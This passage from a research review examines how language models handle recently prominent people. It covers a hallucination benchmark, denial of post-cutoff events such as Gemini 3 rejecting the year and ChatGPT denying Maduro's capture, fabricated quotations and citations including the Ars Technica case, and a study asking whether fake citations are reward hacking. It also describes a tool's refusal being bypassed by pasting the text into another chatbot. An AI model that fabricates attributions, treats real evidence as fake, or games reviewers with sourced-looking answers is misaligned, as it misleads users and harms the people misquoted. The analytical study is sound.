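The last score, EHQ3, measures calibration on unhedged answers only. The software sorts these answers into ten bands by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. EHQ3 is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If a model gives 100 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 30 right, the gap is 0.6 and EHQ3 is 0.4.

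The researchers left out abstentions because models interpreted the confidence question differently. The prompt told models to report zero if they hadn't answered, but they did so for between 7 and 80 per cent of abstentions, depending on the model. Some gave figures such as 0.95, apparently rating their confidence in the decision to abstain.

The overall score is

EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ1 + 0.45 × EHQ2 + 0.25 × EHQ3

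The researchers chose the weights because they judged that confident falsehoods do the most harm. The shares of right and wrong answers in the table are derived from EHQ1 and EHQ2.

| Model | Abstained or hedged | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Calibration (EHQ3) | Overall (EHQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 10% | 16% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 3% | 11% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
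| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 4% | 39% | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28% | 9% | 63% | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The four Claude models ranked highest. GPT-5.4 mini was better calibrated than most but gave confident wrong answers to nearly two-thirds of the questions. In all four pairs of models from the same family, the newer model scored higher, by 0.05 on average. That is encouraging, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend.

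Because confident right answers are rare in this test, EHQ1 and EHQ2 almost duplicate each other, with a correlation of 0.99. Together they make up three-quarters of the overall score, so the test strongly favours models that hold back. Only the document questions check whether models also hold back when they could answer. For 259 of these, the researchers put the missing value back. The models abstained or hedged 97 per cent of the time when the value was missing and gave it correctly 99 per cent of the time when it was present. The questions about events after the cutoff have no such control.

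### What the post-cutoff questions add

On the 750 post-cutoff questions, the 14 models together gave confident right answers 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.6 per cent for obscure facts. A model can get some of these questions right without knowing the answer, for example by guessing that a favourite won. The low figure suggests that most of the questions concern things the models hadn't learned.

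Across the 14 models, those that scored well on invented subjects also scored well on post-cutoff events, with a correlation of 0.95. This is the best available support for using invented names to compare how models will handle recent events. The four high-scoring Claude models probably raise the correlation, since they stand well apart from the rest, but it is still a strong 0.84 when only the models' rankings are compared. The correlation between obscure facts and post-cutoff events was 0.82.

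Like *PhantomBench*, though, EHQ-3000 has no separate label for denials, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar claim might do well on both types. This would raise the correlation even if the model did not recognise the limits of its knowledge.

The post-cutoff events all happened after January 2026, although the models' training data ended at different times. Claude Haiku 3's training data ends in August 2023, so its post-cutoff questions all concerned events at least 29 months later. The test therefore contains little about the weeks just before and after a cutoff, when a newly prominent person may have only a few articles in the data. It also sorts events by field rather than by whether they concern a person.

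Models' scores on post-cutoff events had almost no relation to their scores on the document questions (correlation −0.21, margin of error −0.58 to 0.36). There were too few models to rule out a moderate link, and most did well on the document questions, which left little variation to compare. Still, a model that is cautious about events it never learned of may not notice when an article about a new minister omits her age.

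### How reliable the labels are

To check the software, two people independently labelled 560 of the replies and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.91). The software's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41 across the four labels. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged these into two groups, replies that held back and confident answers. The software was especially poor at recognising hedged answers.

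It also made the models seem more prone to confident wrong answers than they were. In the sample, the software's EHQ1 averaged 0.14 below the human figure, and its EHQ2 averaged 0.15 below. The published percentages of confident wrong answers are therefore probably too high.

The error was 0.116 smaller for the Claude models than for the others, which implies that the software understated EHQ1 by about 0.06 for Claude and 0.17 for the rest. Across all the questions, Claude's average EHQ1 was about 0.41 higher than the other models'. If the sample is representative, better labels would reduce this lead to roughly 0.29. With the human labels, the four Claude models stayed on top and no model moved more than three places, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The check used only 40 replies from each model.

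### Why a recent fact can look false

A model with no record of an event could conclude that the event happened after its training or that it never happened. The right conclusion depends on the current date and on how much coverage the event would have received.

Suppose a user's question makes it 90 per cent likely that some event is real, which is odds of 9 to 1. The model then finds no trace of it in stored knowledge. Let *q* be the chance that the event, if real, came after the training data end, and *m* the chance that the data would have missed it if it came earlier. The odds become

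new odds = old odds × (q + (1 − q) × m)

The values of *m* below are made up for illustration.

| Event | m | Chance it is real if q = 0 | Chance it is real if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new pope | 0.001 | 1% | 82% |
| A new district judge | 0.9 | 89% | 90% |

A model that assumes the present lies within its training data (*q* = 0) should reject the new pope almost completely, because the data would almost certainly include such an event. It should accept the judge, whose appointment might never have reached the data. If the model allows that the event may have happened after its training data ends, it should conclude that both are probably real. On this account, outdated denial can result from sensible reasoning with the wrong date, and it is most likely to affect the most prominent people.

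It is unproven whether models reason like this, but some of their errors look similar. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a system in which a model checking videos against search results treated a lack of evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Another part of the system flagged a real construction accident as fake because it seemed too improbable.

Models may deny claims about new office-holders more often than claims about other newly prominent people. The claim that Leo is pope conflicts with the many pages in the training data that name Francis as pope, which is a further reason for a model to deny it. There is no such conflict when someone becomes famous without replacing anyone, as a singer or a murder suspect does.

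### The year a model assumes

Training encourages a model to treat the present as close to the date its training data ends, because none of that data comes from the period when people will use the model.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this assumption in two ways. They asked models directly for the current year. They also gave them phrases such as "In 2022 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be "was" or a present or future form such as "will". The first year in which the past tense becomes less likely is the year the model's grammar treats as current.

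In 13 base models, this grammatical year was within 10 months of the training cutoff on average. After training as assistants, models also gave a year close to the end of their data when asked. Before that training, the open model OLMo 2 gave different years for different wordings of the question, usually well before its cutoff. When the researchers added 200 years to every date in the assistant training data, the year the model gave also moved 200 years later, but its grammatical year barely changed.

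The researchers tested stating the date in the system prompt as a remedy, using 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. In a small OLMo 2 model that they had trained to use such a prompt, the stated year matched the target 94.6 per cent of the time, but the grammatical year matched only 1.7 per cent of the time. Other models showed the same mismatch. Qwen3.5-9B always named the target year, but its grammatical year matched about 1 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest rate of grammatical matches, at 53 per cent.

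A model could therefore correctly give the date as June 2026 and still write about a May 2026 election as if it hadn't happened. But most of the target years were decades or centuries away. In the small OLMo 2 model, the grammatical year did reach 2029 when the prompt gave that year, so shifts of a year or two may be easier than the overall rate suggests. The experiment also tested only verb tense, not whether models accept new facts about people.

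FinDendro also shows a gap between what models claim to know and what they know. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that it was the end of the month before each fact, the share of facts it claimed to already know fell from 39 to 1 per cent, but its accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent. A date in the prompt can change how a model describes its knowledge without changing what it can recall, and it can't give the model the name of a pope elected after its training data ends.

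### Accepting and resisting correction

The clearest example of a model denying true information because it assumes the wrong date is a conversation that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had with Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. It denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images, it accused him of generating them with AI and pointed to supposed "dead giveaways", according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

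The model treated genuine evidence as fake because it conflicted with the year the model assumed it was. The same could happen if a user pasted in an article about a newly elected leader. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions other users who argued with models over who their political leaders were. These anecdotes can't show how common this behavior is.

Controlled tests more often find that models give way too easily. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models object less to false statements in ordinary requests than when users ask them to check the facts, and that their corrections often mix agreement with disagreement. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), models that had adopted a falsehood accepted a true correction in 108 of 115 cases, even without evidence. Neither test covered recent facts, so the results don't contradict Karpathy's experience.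 A model may give way on most subjects but resist a claim that implies its sense of the date is wrong.

As a remedy, a comment on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post, suggests telling models during training that their knowledge will be months out of date when people use them, and that search results may surprise them. In the calculation above, this would raise *q* for any unfamiliar event, giving the model less reason to deny that the event happened.

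Making models easier to correct is risky. A model that accepts Pope Leo's election because a user insists on it may accept an invented resignation just as easily. *Knowledge After Collapse* tested models by giving them a false correction together with true evidence against it. The models gave a strictly correct answer in only 24 of 115 cases, and those that had started with the right answer kept it in only 22 of 115 cases.

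## Experiments and incidents involving invented quotes and views

People who read about a new justice minister often want to know her views, which a model can misreport in four ways. In the made-up examples below, her only public remark on bail is "Judges should look at each case", from an interview she gave as a regional judge.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | She said, "Our bail law belongs in a museum." | Nobody said these words |
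| Misattributed quotation | She said, "Bail is for the innocent", a line from her predecessor's speech | The words are real, but the speaker is wrong |
| Paraphrase in quotation marks | She said, "Every case deserves its own decision." | The idea is hers, but the wording isn't |
| Inferred view | She wants to restrict bail. (Her party does.) | She has never taken this position |

A view inferred from a politician's party may be right, since membership is some evidence of what she believes, but it is an error to report the guess as her own position. "Her party wants to restrict bail, but I don't know her view" would be accurate. Similarly, a paraphrase can be faithful to what she meant, but readers will take anything in quotation marks to be her exact words.

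### Why views are harder to check than birth dates

A birth date has one correct value that a single official record can establish, but no such record exists for a person's views. The minister may support bail reform in general but oppose a particular bill, change her mind after taking office, or never have told anyone what she thinks. Two careful readers of the same interview could also disagree about her position.

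Quotations seem easier to check, because one recording can prove that she said something. But failing to find the words doesn't prove that she never said them, since no archive holds every interview and speech. If a search would find any words that the archive holds, then after a failed search the odds that a quotation is real become

new odds = old odds × (1 − share of her public remarks in the archive)

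Suppose that, before a search, a quotation is as likely to be real as invented. If the archive searched holds 90 per cent of the person's remarks, a failed search leaves a 9 per cent chance that the quotation is real. If it holds 30 per cent, the chance is 41 per cent. Newly prominent people are probably closer to the second case, because few reporters were recording them before they became famous.

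It can be hard to show that a cited source doesn't exist, even for academic papers, which are indexed in large public databases. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had a model with web search look for 75 references that had no match in three such databases, and eight turned out to be real.

A quote is much easier to check when the answer names its source. If a model attributes a sentence to the minister's blog post of 12 February, the reader only has to search that post. If the sentence isn't there, the attribution is wrong, even if she said the same thing elsewhere.

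### Real words credited to the wrong person

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models thousands of short quotations and asked who wrote each one. They balanced the quoted authors by race and gender in two overlapping ways, and matched the groups by fame, measured by the number of Google results for each name. One of the two resulting datasets has 7,964 quotations from 2,968 authors.

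For each quotation, the researchers used a direct prompt to ask who wrote it and an indirect prompt to ask for a brief summary of the context in which the author had written it. The table shows GPT-5.1's results, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates.

| Prompt | Right author | Wrong author | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Indirect | 13% | 29% | 58% |

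GPT-5.1 was one of the best models in the test, but it named the wrong person for most quotations when asked directly. At least six of the other models named the right author less than 10 per cent of the time. The direct prompt didn't include the option to answer "I don't know", and the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so current chatbots may do better in ordinary use.

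Accuracy rose with the author's fame. Berman and colleagues think this is partly because famous people appear more often in training data, but they also suggest that a model may attribute a quotation to a certain author because it is the type of thing that author "would have said". If so, a model could credit a new minister's remark about bail to a better-known politician with similar opinions. The test doesn't show how often this happens, because the published results don't separate wrong answers by the fame of the person wrongly named.

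Fame explained only part of the difference in accuracy. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right about 10 percentage points more often for white men than for any other group, even though the groups were equally famous. Models might therefore credit two people unequally for their words even if both enter the news on the same day with similar coverage.

The results apply only partly to newly prominent people. The quotations came from a collection that other researchers described in 2018, so the people quoted had long been quotable. Google results would also be a misleading measure of fame for someone who became prominent last week, because all the pages about them may be newer than the model's training data. And the test asks the model who said a given quotation, whereas someone curious about a minister would ask for a quotation from that minister, which the model could invent entirely.

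In a further test, the researchers added five quotations with their authors to the prompt, including the one being tested. This solved most of the problem, and the models answered the direct question almost perfectly. But some models still left out the speaker when given the indirect prompt, which didn't ask for one. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to name the right author about 17 per cent of the time with that prompt, compared with about 4 per cent for GPT-5.1.

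### Planting an expert who doesn't exist

A user can also introduce the false attribution. Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, had GPT-5.1 interview nine models about eight well-known ideas, such as natural selection and Newton's second law. The interviewer first asked for an explanation, an example and a checkable detail. In the fourth turn, it mentioned an invented expert, agreement or technical term and asked the model to comment. One of the invented experts was "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology".

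Before each interview, Baxi gave the model a reference text on the subject at one of five lengths, from the full text to nothing. The experiment produced 360 conversations of five turns each. Three language models then scored each reply for accuracy from 0 to 1. In 18 per cent of the conversations, the reply to the trap scored below 0.5.

Baxi concludes that models that were good at rejecting the traps were also the most robust overall, but the reported correlation between the two is −0.817. Since a higher score means a more accurate reply, the negative sign implies that models that handled the traps better tended to rank lower overall. This may be because the formula for the overall index divides by a measure of accuracy. GPT-5 had the highest value on that measure and came seventh of nine. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which models resist invented experts.

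The 18 per cent figure is more useful, though it combines all the kinds of trap, with no separate rate for people. It also doesn't distinguish a model that mistakes Professor Vance for a real person from one that goes along with the user out of politeness. Baxi argues that a fifth turn, which presses the model for more about the fiction, helps to tell them apart, since politeness alone shouldn't lead it to add new details. That seems only partly convincing, because a model that is going along with the user might also invent details when pressed.

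Saying that Professor Vance doesn't exist is correct, but the same reply about a real scientist who became known last month would be wrong because it relies on outdated information.

### Invented references

A reference to a book or paper is also an attribution, because it credits named people with a piece of writing. Researchers have studied invented references far more closely than invented quotations, since they can check references against databases.

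*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether the training that turns base models into assistants makes them invent more references. Naboulsi registered his predictions before running any model, then put 900 questions about law, medicine and other research to 12 versions of open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. A third of the questions concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct reference.

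The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. When Naboulsi asked the assistants a question without further instructions, an estimated 34 per cent of their answers contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to 74 per cent when he also asked for at least two citations, but only to 45 per cent when he asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Most of the increase therefore came from the request for citations rather than the extra length.

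In the three base models, asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate from 9 to 1 per cent. This may be because they seldom cited anything, rather than because they were more careful. One included a reference in only 5 per cent of its answers. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, fabricated more when he asked for citations, so the fall may not be typical. The rise among the assistants barely changed when he added more models.

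Asking a chatbot for a quotation could have a similar effect. When a user writes "Give me two quotes from the minister about bail", a model can easily fill the familiar form of a quotation with plausible words. In a fourth version of the prompt, Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. With that version, 32 per cent of answers included a reference, compared with 68 per cent for the plain question. He didn't test quotations, but adding the same statement to a request for quotes would be a simple precaution.

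Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. To test whether this was possible, he built a simple judge that based its choices only on surface features of the citations, not on whether the works existed. It chose the assistant's answer over the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs, mainly because the assistant cited more. A human rater who doesn't check quotations might likewise prefer an answer that contains several.

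But fabrication rose about as much for well-known works as for obscure ones, contrary to his main prediction. He had reasoned that if training rewards invention, fabrication should rise most steeply for obscure works, where a model can't recall the real reference but an invented one would still look right. The experiment also didn't change what training rewarded, so the assistants may just have learned to follow instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they didn't have.

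Naboulsi also looked for an internal sign of fabrication in one 8-billion-parameter assistant. A probe he trained to separate true general statements from false ones did no better than chance at spotting fabricated references. A probe he trained on references did much better, with an AUROC of 0.89 on new questions. This is stronger evidence of a readable signal for wrong answers than the earlier experiments on names provided, but it covers only one small model and one kind of error, and it doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

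Naser's result is closer to the problem of recent fame. Ten commercial models produced almost 70,000 references, and the share that the databases couldn't match ranged from 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the prompt asked for "recent and influential" work, 74 per cent of the references had no match, compared with 55 per cent for "seminal and foundational" work. The 74 per cent figure is higher than any model's overall rate, so the comparison evidently covers only some of the prompts. All ten models did worse on recent work. This fits the idea that models have learned less about the newest material, although new papers may also be harder to find in databases.

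No model gave a formal reference in any of the 3,030 replies to questions that didn't ask for one. Naser takes this as evidence that prompts cause the behaviour. The assistants Naboulsi tested cited works without being explicitly asked, but many of his questions were about particular works.

Models can also attach the wrong names to real papers, which resembles crediting real words to the wrong person. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models named a real, indexed paper in more than 40% of responses, but often got the authors wrong. The paper concludes that finding a source and attributing it are separate abilities, and recommends giving models the complete record instead of letting them fill in the names.

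References are an imperfect stand-in for quotations, because a paper has a fixed title and usually a database entry, while most of what people say is never written down. Naboulsi had a mild version of this problem with court opinions, since the academic databases don't cover many of them. When the legal database had no match for an opinion, he labelled it "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated", and a separate judge with web access then tried to determine whether it was real. A study of quotations would need the "unverifiable" label even more.

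Invented references also differ from invented quotations because a model can often infer roughly what a politician would say, while titles and author lists are arbitrary details, like birthdays. Invented quotations may therefore be closer to the truth and harder for readers to doubt. Finally, Naboulsi limited the real works he used to those published before 2023, so his fabrication rates don't cover material from around a model's cutoff.

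### Guessing a politician's views from the party

A model that knows only the new minister's party could present the party's programme as her own. To measure this, researchers would need a record of individual politicians' views, including where they disagree with their parties. Available tests mostly use the positions of parties, which publish manifestos and answer official questionnaires. For example, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) describes a German test with 4,788 official positions from 64 parties.

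In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven models on eight large parties in Japan and South Korea. Their answer key came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders label each statement in a party's manifesto by topic. The share of statements on a topic shows how much the party emphasised that topic, but not which side the party took. The researchers divided these shares into four levels, from "not a stated priority" to "core priority".

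The models were much better at comparing parties than at rating a single party. They correctly identified which of four parties emphasised an issue most 58 per cent of the time, while always naming the same party would have scored 22 per cent. They chose the right level of emphasis for a single party only 22 per cent of the time, below the 38 per cent they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority".

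When the researchers put the correct levels in the prompt, the models chose the right one 96 per cent of the time, so they could use the scale but evidently lacked the facts. A model might similarly have learned that the minister's party is tougher on crime than its rivals, but not what the party proposes on bail, and then invent a specific proposal.

The prompt told models to say so if they weren't confident about a party's platform. They differed greatly in how often they did.

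| Model | Right level | One level off | Two or more levels off | Said it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 3% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 44% | 25% | 4% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 31% | 44% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly more right answers than Claude Sonnet but about 15 times as many badly wrong ones. Attia and Chudziak chose large parties because a pilot test showed that models' knowledge of small ones was "thin, unreliable", so results for little-known parties would probably be worse.

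The researchers also found that an official record can mislead. One Manifesto Project category, "Economic Goals", covers only general economic statements that fit no other category. Parties with detailed economic plans therefore score low on it, but the models confidently described economic goals as a core priority for those parties. The researchers left this category out of their main results. A similar mismatch in a test of politicians' views could make a reasonable answer look like a fabrication.

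The Spanish study *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) offers a better design for studying individuals, although the three party leaders it covers are famous. For each leader, the researchers asked the model separately whether it recognised the name, what party and role the person had, where they stood between left and right, and what their positions were on issues such as housing and immigration. They asked each set of questions in five wordings. They treated the answers as a description of what the model had learned about each leader, not of the leader's actual views.

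The same separation could show that a model knows a new minister's party but nothing about her opinions. If the model then attributed the same positions to her as to an invented member of that party, it would probably be relying on a stereotype. Neither the Spanish study nor the tests of parties made this comparison, so it is not known how often models replace a new politician's views with her party's.

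### Speaking as the person

Some users ask a model to play a person, for instance by answering questions "as the justice minister". The reply becomes a false quotation when someone copies it into an article or takes it as evidence of what the minister thinks, but not while everyone treats it as fiction.

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, tested whether models playing a person stick to what that person could have known. They asked four models to play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, then asked who was president of the United States at various times. Marilyn Monroe died in 1962 and couldn't have known who became president in 1989, so the researchers expected a model playing her to decline questions about later presidents.

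The models rarely abstained when asked about events after the person's death. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 18.7 per cent of these questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 9.6 per cent, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano on less than 3 per cent each. Llama often gave an answer even after abstaining. A model playing Marie Curie replied that she didn't know who the 46th president was, but that her husband had just told her it was Joe Biden.

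The instructions told models to output only the answer, which probably discouraged them from abstaining. Bai and colleagues also accept that some users may want a character who knows about later events. The errors that role-play introduced are harder to defend. All four models answered perfectly when speaking as themselves, but in role, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for three of them. Accuracy also fell when they played six living public figures.

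Tests on Llama's internal activity suggest one reason for the low rate of abstention. A probe could tell dead people from living ones almost perfectly when the prompt asked for information about them, but only about 85 per cent of the time when the model was playing them. For both kinds of prompt, the probes were least accurate for years close to the person's death. This fits the behaviour of Llama and Claude, whose abstention rates rose gradually around the year of death.

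The questions were about presidents, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models make up a person's opinions. The minister's case also differs because she keeps giving interviews after the model's training data end, whereas a dead person's knowledge ends before the model's. A model playing her should therefore decline because *it* doesn't know what she has said, even though she does. If models seldom decline when the cutoff is as clear as a death, they may do so even less often when they have to work it out from their own training dates.

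### The Ars Technica case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent. A blog under that name then accused him of "gatekeeping". According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, outsiders couldn't tell whether an AI had acted alone. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, which Willison (2026) linked to on 12 February. Several reporters soon contacted him.

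The technology news site Ars Technica published its article the next day. The article attributed several quotes to Shambaugh's blog, including a warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media found that this quote wasn't in his post. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the quotes "never existed" and that Ars Technica hadn't contacted him.

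Ars Technica withdrew the article later the same Friday, according to 404 Media, or that Sunday, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. An apology appeared in its place on Sunday. In the apology, *Editor’s Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher blamed "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called the case apparently isolated.

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from collecting its text, though anyone can read it in a browser. He guessed that a reporter had asked a chatbot for quotes and that the chatbot had made them up when it couldn't open the page.

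Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article, gave a different explanation. He said he was ill with a fever and wanted to add material from Shambaugh's post to a draft. He first tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, the tool refused to process the post because it described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* quotes him as saying he then "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh’s words".

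If Edwards is right, ChatGPT had Shambaugh's actual words in its input, so ignorance of a newly prominent person can't explain the error. Without the ChatGPT conversation, it is hard to say whether ChatGPT presented the sentences as quotations or Edwards mistook a summary for the original. The first would be a failure of grounding by the model, while the second would be mainly a human mistake. It is also hard to say whether the sentences were close enough to Shambaugh's meaning to count as paraphrases.

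Edwards took full responsibility and said that his co-author had no part in the error. Harrison Dupré reports that Ars Technica later dismissed Edwards. One incident can't show how often AI tools produce false quotations, and this one came to light because the person quoted read the article and remembered what he had written. Readers who had first heard of Shambaugh that week had no reason to find the false quotations odd. But the article named its source, so an editor who knew nothing about him could have caught the error by searching one blog post for the quoted words.

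## Whether assistants search for the person, and what they do with the results

Chatbots can now search the web, and the major companies advertise this as a way to find information from after the training cutoff. But a search helps only if the assistant completes several steps, and each step is harder when the person has a common name and only a week of news coverage.

Suppose the new justice minister, Julia Meyer, has the same name as an Olympic swimmer, and a user asks, "What did Julia Meyer say about bail?" The failures below are made up.

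| Step | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Decide to search | The assistant answers from stored knowledge and invents a remark |
| Write the query | It searches for "Julia Meyer bail" without "justice minister" |
| Find the right person | It reads about the swimmer, who once posted bail for a friend |
| Choose sources | It picks a site that made up a quotation |
| Report only what the sources contain | It adds a law degree that no page mentions |

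The chance of a good answer is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If each of the five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the assistant gives a good answer 77 per cent of the time. If it decides to search only half the time and the other steps stay the same, that falls to 41 per cent. An assistant can sometimes recover from a bad query by trying another, but only if it decides to search in the first place.

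### The Maduro test

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It tested the search service Perplexity and the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, chosen because most people use those versions. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT's reply, which began "That didn't happen", said that Maduro was still in power, and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media had confused the user. Perplexity also rejected the premise of the question. The AI critic Gary Marcus, whom Wired interviewed, writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

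Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). They asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they blamed ChatGPT's inconsistent decisions about when to search.

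Searching takes time and computing power, so most products don't do it for every question. Software chooses which tools to use based on the question and its context, and companies don't disclose how. It might skip a search even when the model's stored knowledge is insufficient. The Tow Center researchers argue that when a company advertises live search, failing to use it for a plain question about the news is a product defect, and that users can't be expected to anticipate that failure.

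Their explanation is plausible, but one repeat of one question can't establish it. Far more coverage of the capture existed by 5 January, and OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime. Marcus found that ChatGPT had apparently stopped making the error within a couple of hours, and he assumed, without direct evidence, that OpenAI had patched it. In a separate test by the Indian news site Republic World (2026), ChatGPT called the capture fictitious while three other chatbots answered. To measure inconsistency properly, researchers would need to send the same question many times within a few minutes and record whether the assistant searched each time.

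Perplexity's failure may have had another cause. A spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore devoted fewer resources to it. If surprising questions get less checking, people who become famous through a shocking event are at a disadvantage.

CJR seems too generous in calling Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". The date applied only to his presidency, and the answer also stated flatly that no invasion had taken place. This outdated denial was worse than admitting ignorance because it told users who had the facts right that they had been misled.

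The Maduro test concerned a new event involving a man who had been famous for years. As with a new president or pope, the models had plenty of stored knowledge that conflicted with the news. With a previously unknown murder suspect, an assistant may be less likely to deny the news and more likely to make up a biography. The test shows that an assistant with search can fail to use it when it matters, but the failure rate could be higher or lower for unfamiliar people.

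### When a search is worth its cost

Searching for everything would waste time on questions such as the capital of France. In principle, an assistant should search when

(chance of being right with search − chance of being right without it) × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a search

If a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 needless searches, a search is worthwhile when it raises the chance of being right by more than 5 percentage points. A model that is 60 per cent sure where the minister studied law should search if that would make its answer 90 per cent reliable. It shouldn't search if it is 99.9 per cent sure that Paris is the capital of France, because a search could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

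Searching when confidence is low works only if the model estimates its own accuracy well. Low confidence can prompt a search for facts the model never learned, but not for facts that have changed since its training, because the model may still assign high confidence to the claim that Francis is pope.

The assistant could instead decide whether to search based on how familiar the name is. That would help with many newly prominent people, but perhaps not with Julia Meyer, because the swimmer of the same name may have made it familiar. It wouldn't help with "Who is the justice minister?", which contains no name.

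A third option is to search whenever the question is about something that can change, however confident the model is. If an office changes hands about every four years and the model's data are a year old, the stored answer will be wrong roughly a quarter of the time. Three out of four searches would only confirm the stored answer, but searching would still be worthwhile under the assumptions above, because reliable results would raise accuracy by far more than 5 points.

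### What developers tell their models

Anthropic may have adopted this third rule for a time. In *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, the user elvec1o posted what was supposedly a leaked system prompt from April 2026. Under this prompt, Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, including who holds a role, and confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". Anthropic has not confirmed the text.

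Anthropic's published prompt for the same model contains no such rule. The leak could still be genuine, because the published prompts seem to be incomplete. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from its published prompt, and the model replied that its instructions on web search and citations were also in separate, unpublished blocks. A model's description of its own prompt isn't proof, but this one is consistent with the difference between the leaked and published texts.

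The published prompts give more detail on what Claude should do *without* search. The table summarises how Anthropic's instructions have changed. The first two rows come from Anthropic's *System Prompts* and the last from its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Prompt | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | After giving precise details about a very obscure person, warn that they may be hallucinated |
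| A prompt for a model with knowledge to December 2024 | Answer questions about events very close to the cutoff, but say that information may be limited |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Flag any name or fact that it can't verify, and admit ignorance if it has no real basis for one |
| Claude Opus 5, November 2026 | Name the last known office-holder, say this may be outdated and suggest a search |

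The 2024 rule defined obscure information as information that appears no more than once or twice on the internet. A model can estimate this only from its training data, so it could apply the rule to a retired chemist but might also apply it to a minister who is now on every front page. The later rule about events close to the cutoff fits newly prominent people better, because it allows for the possibility that the training data contains only the first reports. The November 2026 prompt has no separate rule for this period, but it tells Claude to say when it isn't certain of something it recalls.

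Under the November prompt, Claude should neither confirm nor deny claims about events after its training cutoff that it can't check. If a user without search says that Julia Meyer is the new justice minister, Claude should say that it can't verify this, rather than that her predecessor is still in office. This rule is meant to prevent denials based on outdated information, but the user then has to turn on search or look up the answer elsewhere.

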